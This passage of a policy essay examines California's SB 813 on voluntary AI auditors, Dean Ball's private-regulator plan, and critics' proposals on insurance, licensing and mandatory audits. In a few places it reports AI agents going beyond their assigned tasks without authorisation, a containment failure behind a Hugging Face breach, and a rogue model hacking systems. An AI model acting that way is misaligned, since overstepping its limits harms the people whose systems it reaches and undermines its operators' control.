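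TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association opposed the bill. TechNet pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and warned that developers would face conflicting definitions of best practice. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI.

TechNet and the Chamber had earlier opposed AB 1405, a separate bill about AI auditors, partly because AI auditing had no proper standards or professional oversight. The committee's staff thought this gap was the main obstacle to independent audits in California, and SB 813 was an attempt to fill it. The two groups could reply that they wanted international bodies to fill it instead. But they had now opposed SB 813 with and without immunity, and with standards written by private experts and by a state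 commission, so it is hard to tell what version they would have accepted.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, because the state would have to hire AI experts and staff to turn advice into formal standards. The state's Department of Technology warned that the commission's work would overlap with its own duties under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards from the bill, probably because of these objections, and gave a much smaller job to the existing Government Operations Agency.

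Two days later, on 26 August, he changed the bill to let a company pay the IVO that was assessing it. The 24 August version had barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it was assessing. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on 30 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 37–0 the same day.

### What the law does

Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

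GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints in full the short enacted text, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. The law defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having expertise in assessing AI risk. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish what applicants have to submit and how it will judge them. It must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge a company the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

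The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Possible grounds include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency, which must report their findings to the legislature.

No developer has to hire an IVO. If one does, the public may not learn much, because the IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding but does not have to include its findings. The 2025 versions of the bill would have required each MRO to report its combined certification results, the fixes it had ordered and whether companies had made them.

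The liability protection was reduced to one sentence, which the Assembly privacy committee's amendments added in July. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit carried out under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this. The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent listed in the Senate's final analysis, objected that nobody had defined these standards and that courts might come to expect voluntary audits. It was right that the standards were undefined. The sentence made sense when a commission was going to publish standards, but the enacted law requires the agency to publish only its requirements and criteria for IVOs.

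Anthropic, Encode and Fathom supported the final bill. Anthropic argued that ordinary AI audits check a company's internal controls, whereas IVOs can test the models themselves. It called the law a "simple but important step" towards requiring such tests. By then Anthropic's chief executive wanted mandatory testing of frontier models by outside experts, and Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits of large developers. Some supporters therefore saw SB 813 as preparation for the compulsory regulation that Ball's voluntary plan was meant to replace.

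The table compares the law with the seven parts of Ball's April plan.

| Ball's plan | SB 813 as enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A government commission licenses competent, independent private regulators | An existing agency designates IVOs for their expertise and independence | Survived, without the commission |
| Developers can choose certification, with published standards and annual audits | Developers can choose to hire an IVO, but the law creates no certificate and no audit schedule | Weakened |
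| Certified developers get a safe harbor | A court may consider an audit as evidence | Disappeared |
| The commission audits private regulators and decides on renewal | IVOs report on themselves each year, and designations have no fixed term | Weakened |
| Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers lose the safe harbor | No safe harbor to lose | Disappeared |
| A private regulator can withdraw a developer's protection | No protection to withdraw | Disappeared |
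| The commission can revoke a private regulator's license | The agency can suspend an IVO or end its designation | Survived, with a milder penalty added |

The surviving provisions mostly cover supervision of the private bodies, while the deleted ones gave developers a reason to use them. The power to suspend an IVO improves on Ball's plan, which had no penalty milder than revocation. But developers whose IVO is disgraced now lose only the value of a voluntary audit, whereas under Ball's plan they would lose protection from lawsuits. They therefore have less reason to avoid a lax IVO, but also less to gain from one, since a favourable audit no longer gives them immunity.

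The law avoids most of the danger Ball described in 2024, because the Government Operations Agency has so little power over developers that it is a poor target for capture. It can't set rules for them, demand their safety plans or take them to court, so a teachers' union that wanted to restrict AI tutors would get little from it.

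## 2026: whether private auditors can stay independent, and where Ball stands now

A company that hires an IVO under SB 813 will choose and pay it, so AI companies might capture the auditors even if no one captures the state agency. That risk grows as lawmakers give auditors more influence. Connecticut has authorized a pilot in which an IVO's certificate would help a company in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs.

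### Auditors who depend on their clients

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued against this arrangement in AI Frontiers that same month. An IVO wants repeat business, so it has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer can shop around for one that does. Ball expected competition to keep private regulators honest, but Weil expects it to make them lax, as it did with the credit rating agencies before 2008.

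Weil thinks a liability shield makes this worse. He argues that the threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to reduce any risk it can reduce cheaply, and that a shield leaves it with a reason to do only what qualifies for the shield. He gives SB 813 as an example and says it failed, but the bill had lost its shield in January and became law six weeks after he wrote. His argument still applies to Ball's 2025 plan, which included one.

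Defenders of IVOs usually say that government would license them and punish lax ones. Weil replies that the licensing body would need enough expertise to question technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If government could build such a body, it would have much less reason to hand the work to private auditors.

This is a serious problem for Ball, whose case for private regulators rests largely on government's lack of expertise. Weil overstates it a little, because checking an auditor is easier than doing the audit. An agency could have two IVOs test the same model and compare their results. But even that takes money and skilled staff. A draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license the IVOs. CAISI's budget is $15 million. Third Way, a think tank that wants compulsory government vetting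 of models, considers that too little even to test them.

Finance has tried private regulation for much longer. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Graham Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on past financial crises to argue that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

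The warning fits a FINRA for AI better than it fits Ball's plan, because Ball wanted private regulators to be independent of the industry and to compete with each other. But FINRA's history raises another difficulty for him, which Frazier (2026) describes in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in reserve. An early SEC chairman compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and write rules, so the private bodies survived but the government increasingly decided what they did.

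If the same thing happened to AI, Ball's licensing commission would gradually become the central regulator he wanted to avoid. A scandal at one private regulator would be enough to start the process. Frazier thinks some of the SEC's expansion was justified. Courts also push for more government supervision, because the Constitution requires more of it when a private body has more power over companies that never agreed to that power. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case, since expulsion could put the firm out of business.

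Frazier still wants private evaluators, with separate ones for cybersecurity, biology and other risks, each under the agency that already handles that subject. He would leave decisions such as blocking a model to government. This would at least avoid giving every lobby the same body to target.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil proposes replacing IVOs with insurers. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance that paid for the harm it caused. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an outside firm to do the testing, and could refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, but a new frontier training run would trigger a new assessment.

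He takes much of his evidence from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products and which supporters of IVOs often cite as proof that private certification works. Weil points out that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, because they lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want the mark to be honest. With AI, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything, such as the owners of a system that a rogue model hacks.

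Government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Weil says this requires no expert judgment about which models are safe. That may be true of checking solvency, but setting a sensible minimum for a frontier developer requires estimating how much damage its models could do.

The larger limit, Weil concedes, is that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. For these risks he would keep some public oversight and make insurers disclose their assessments. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and awarding punitive damages after near misses. These are sensible additions, but catastrophic risk is the main reason for regulating frontier developers separately, and his plan would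 still need a capable public body to oversee it.

His best reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and catastrophic harm. The week before he wrote, OpenAI had disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which Weil blamed on weakened safeguards and failed containment. An insurer would have reason to demand better containment simply to avoid paying for such break-ins.

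Insurers would also need information they don't have. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the risk controls they claim. Weil cites cyber insurance as a case where insurers covered a new risk before they had much data, but CSIS notes that it took about 20 years to mature and that insurers learned to price the risk without learning to reduce it. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Insurers would therefore probably still need something like IVOs, but the insurer would be the client and would want to hear bad news before signing the policy.

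The insurance plan also requires the lawsuits that Ball wanted to block. If victims can't sue a developer over misuse, its insurer won't have to pay for misuse and has no reason to care about it. Ball could answer that if juries are as erratic as he fears, premiums will partly reflect the chance of a bad verdict rather than the danger of the model. The value of each plan depends heavily on how well courts would handle these cases.

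### A free-market objection, and Fathom's answers

Kristian Stout criticized IVOs from the other side in May 2026, on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) responded to a recent post in which Ball tried to reconcile his opposition to broad advance regulation with serious risks in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity. Stout also drew on Ball's remarks on the podcast EconTalk.

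Stout shares Weil's worry about who pays the auditors, and he thinks the IVO model brings back the regulation it is supposed to replace. IVOs would need licenses, access to companies' private systems, and authority to demand information and suspend certificates. Stout sees this as state oversight with a new layer of intermediaries. He also thinks the model fails to address the real danger, which comes from particular capabilities in the wrong hands. He would rather monitor access to the most sensitive capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like the ones banks run on customers. He wants defensive AI to spread widely, and fears that a few licensed gatekeepers would slow it down.

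Identity checks would probably stop some criminals more cheaply than auditing the whole company. But someone still has to verify that the developer carries out the checks, and they don't prevent harm that a model causes without a malicious user. Ball later said the Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can go beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators did not authorize.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, had already answered parts of these objections. It held a workshop on IVOs in Paris in February 2026, where Hadfield gave the opening talk. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's summary of the day, says that competition between IVOs "drives a race to the top on evaluations". This is mostly a hope, because it depends on developers wanting the most searching test they can buy, and the same summary reports that industry demand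 for independent assurance is still too weak.

The workshop's model has a better safeguard because government would set the safety outcomes and license the IVOs that check them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from June 2026, explains why the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should all be separate. An IVO that can't write its own standard has less room to please a client. Fathom also wants rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence for licensed evaluators, and calls OpenAI's proposal to let developers hire their own auditors the weakest of the three it compared.

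Those rules would help, but Fathom doesn't explain how an IVO could be financially independent of a developer that pays it. Fathom later supported the final version of SB 813, which allows such payments and sets no safety outcomes. The law forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still decline to hire the IVO again the next year.

Fathom has a good technical argument against Stout, partly taken from OpenAI. A model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget it is given, so testing a capability in isolation may miss the danger. Fathom compares such testing to crash-testing an engine without the car.

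Fathom also gave up part of the voluntary model. It now thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It adds that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one. That is a large concession, since a lenient auditor would do the most damage where the risks are catastrophic.

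### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Brookings says such audits are rapidly becoming the standard among states. That seems premature, since California's new law and Connecticut's pilot are both voluntary.

Requiring audits addresses Leicht's worry that a developer could leave the scheme just before releasing its most dangerous model. It also answers TechNet's complaint that SB 813 gave companies no reason to take part. A state that requires audits doesn't have to reward companies for them, so it can leave victims' right to sue intact, and Weil's argument about liability shields no longer applies.

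Requiring audits doesn't make the auditor independent, and may even make the problem worse. A company that volunteers for an audit probably wants to impress customers or insurers, who will ignore a worthless certificate, while one that is forced to have an audit may only want to pass as cheaply as possible. Mandatory audits work better if someone other than the developer picks the auditor, or if government regularly checks the auditor's work.

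A failed audit also doesn't stop a dangerous release unless someone has the power to act on it. The draft federal bill would have IVOs alert attorneys general, who could ask a court for an order. Anthropic would let the government block a model that independent evaluators found unacceptably risky. These powers make audits matter more, but they also bring back Ball's original fear. If a company can't sell a model without passing, teachers' unions and medical associations have a much stronger reason to influence what the test includes.

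### Ball's views after the White House

Ball worked at the White House science office from April to August 2025 and was the main author of America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published on 23 July. The plan called for federal deregulation and opposed many state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks links between government and business. Ball says he also wrote about catastrophic risk in the plan. He later regretted not arguing more forcefully, while in government, against people who dismissed that risk.

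In 2025 he also supported SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047. He had come to take the risks more seriously because of the abilities of new "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and unlike the version of SB 1047 he attacked in 2024, it created no Frontier Model Division. The state still gets a file of developers' safety promises, which was the source of leverage in his school story. But he could reasonably think that public disclosure carries less risk than an agency with auditors and fees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that September, he said his main concern about regulation was that it could lock in a bad arrangement and cause the outcome people wanted to avoid.

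By June 2026 the federal government was controlling the release of frontier models without a statute written for that purpose. President Trump had signed an executive order setting up an officially voluntary testing program. According to Third Way, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Lawfare reported that the government later reversed the ban. Ball wrote that OpenAI also seemed to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

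He attacked this in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a list of 35 points. He argued that the administration had in effect created a licensing system, but that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get a license. Until a standard existed, officials would keep refusing. Developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, so every week of delay was expensive. Delay also held back safeguards, which developers could only improve by seeing how people used the model. He also thought that restricting frontier AI to a few powerful organisations was dangerous in itself.

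The episode only partly fits Ball's 2024 forecast. He had predicted that officials would have wide discretion and a vague standard, which is roughly what he now described. But he had expected teachers, doctors and lawyers to drive the process, and fear of what the models could do drove it instead. Ball called the underlying security concerns legitimate.

His remedy begins with the safety frameworks that developers already publish under laws in California, New York and Illinois. He would make those requirements federal and have expert private auditors check that developers follow their own frameworks. The auditors would also examine how companies manage AI that helps build its successors. A federal agency or a council of officials would license the auditors. He would keep them private mostly for the reasons he gave in 2025, including pay, speed and the use of AI in auditing, but he adds that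 foreign governments might trust a private body more than an American agency.

Ball has therefore kept much of the 2025 plan, but the safe harbor is no longer essential to it. He now lists protection from lawsuits as one possible reward for certification, alongside a rule that government will buy only from certified companies. He also accepts that government could make certification compulsory. Even without these measures, he expects large companies to avoid uncertified developers and insurers to be wary of them. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but Fathom's workshop had found little demand for independent assurance only four months earlier.

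In Ball's 2025 plan, private regulators would write the safety standards, but now developers write them first, and the auditors or a government agency might take over later. Ball recognizes the objection that companies would be writing the standards they are judged by, but answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that there is little time. This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement, but it is very close to the deference to industry expertise that he described in 2025 as the textbook route to capture. Fathom rejects such deference and insists that IVOs test the models themselves.

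Ball imagines separate auditors for cyber risks, biological risks and AI that improves itself, much as Frazier does. If each risk had only one auditor, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one, but Ball's plan would lose the competition that was supposed to replace a government monopoly. Ball doesn't say how many auditors there should be, or who would choose and pay them.

### The move to OpenAI

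Ball announced on 18 June 2026, shortly before that essay, that he was joining OpenAI. He started on 6 July as head of Strategic Futures, a small new team that works on proposals for legislation and on the company's internal governance. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he explains that frontier developers are likely to shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and that he could not develop his ideas further from outside such a company. He told Axios that he chose OpenAI because many of the key recent breakthroughs had happened there.

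Ball made independence a condition of taking his job at OpenAI. Nobody at the company approves or edits his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and he can disagree with the company in public. He may have to stay silent about lawsuits and confidential plans. He also said he didn't expect to disagree with OpenAI sharply, since he shares many of its aims. The guarantee doesn't cover the legislative proposals his team prepares for OpenAI.

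His first post there, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), appeared in August. He and his team consider concentration of power the most serious long-term risk from AI. States have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and AI might free them from that need. He accepts that a small category of risks requires collective action, but wants it to be "as narrow and modest as possible". He also writes more sympathetically about interest groups than he did in 2024, saying they are right to worry about losing their say in decisions.

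The Revolving Door Project's profile of Ball sets out the case for suspicion. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying about AI and related issues in the first half of 2026, and paid outside firms another $660,000. One of its main lobbying priorities is federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Ball has repeatedly supported preemption, and both he and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The profile also lists him as an adviser to METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), two nonprofits that work on evaluating or auditing AI. In his June essay he disclosed his tie to Fathom and his coming job, but he named METR and AVERI as part of the emerging system of auditors without mentioning a connection to either. The profile doesn't give start dates for those roles.

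Ball's job now gives him a direct interest in rules that suit OpenAI, which is a reason to read his new proposals with more caution. The job can't explain views he published two years before he took it, although OpenAI may have hired him partly because it liked them. His June essay was stricter than the company's own policy on one point. He wanted government to license auditors, while OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would, by Fathom's account, let developers retain their own. But his position on who writes the first safety standards is convenient for every frontier developer, including OpenAI.

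None of this makes his older arguments better or worse. Anyone can check the evidence on whether agencies can hire enough experts, or whether a lobby can bend a vague standard. His arguments already had two weak points in April 2025, when he discounted the industry's influence on regulators and had no good way to stop developers from favouring lenient ones. Both errors help AI companies, so his new job is a good reason to look for the same errors in whatever he proposes next.
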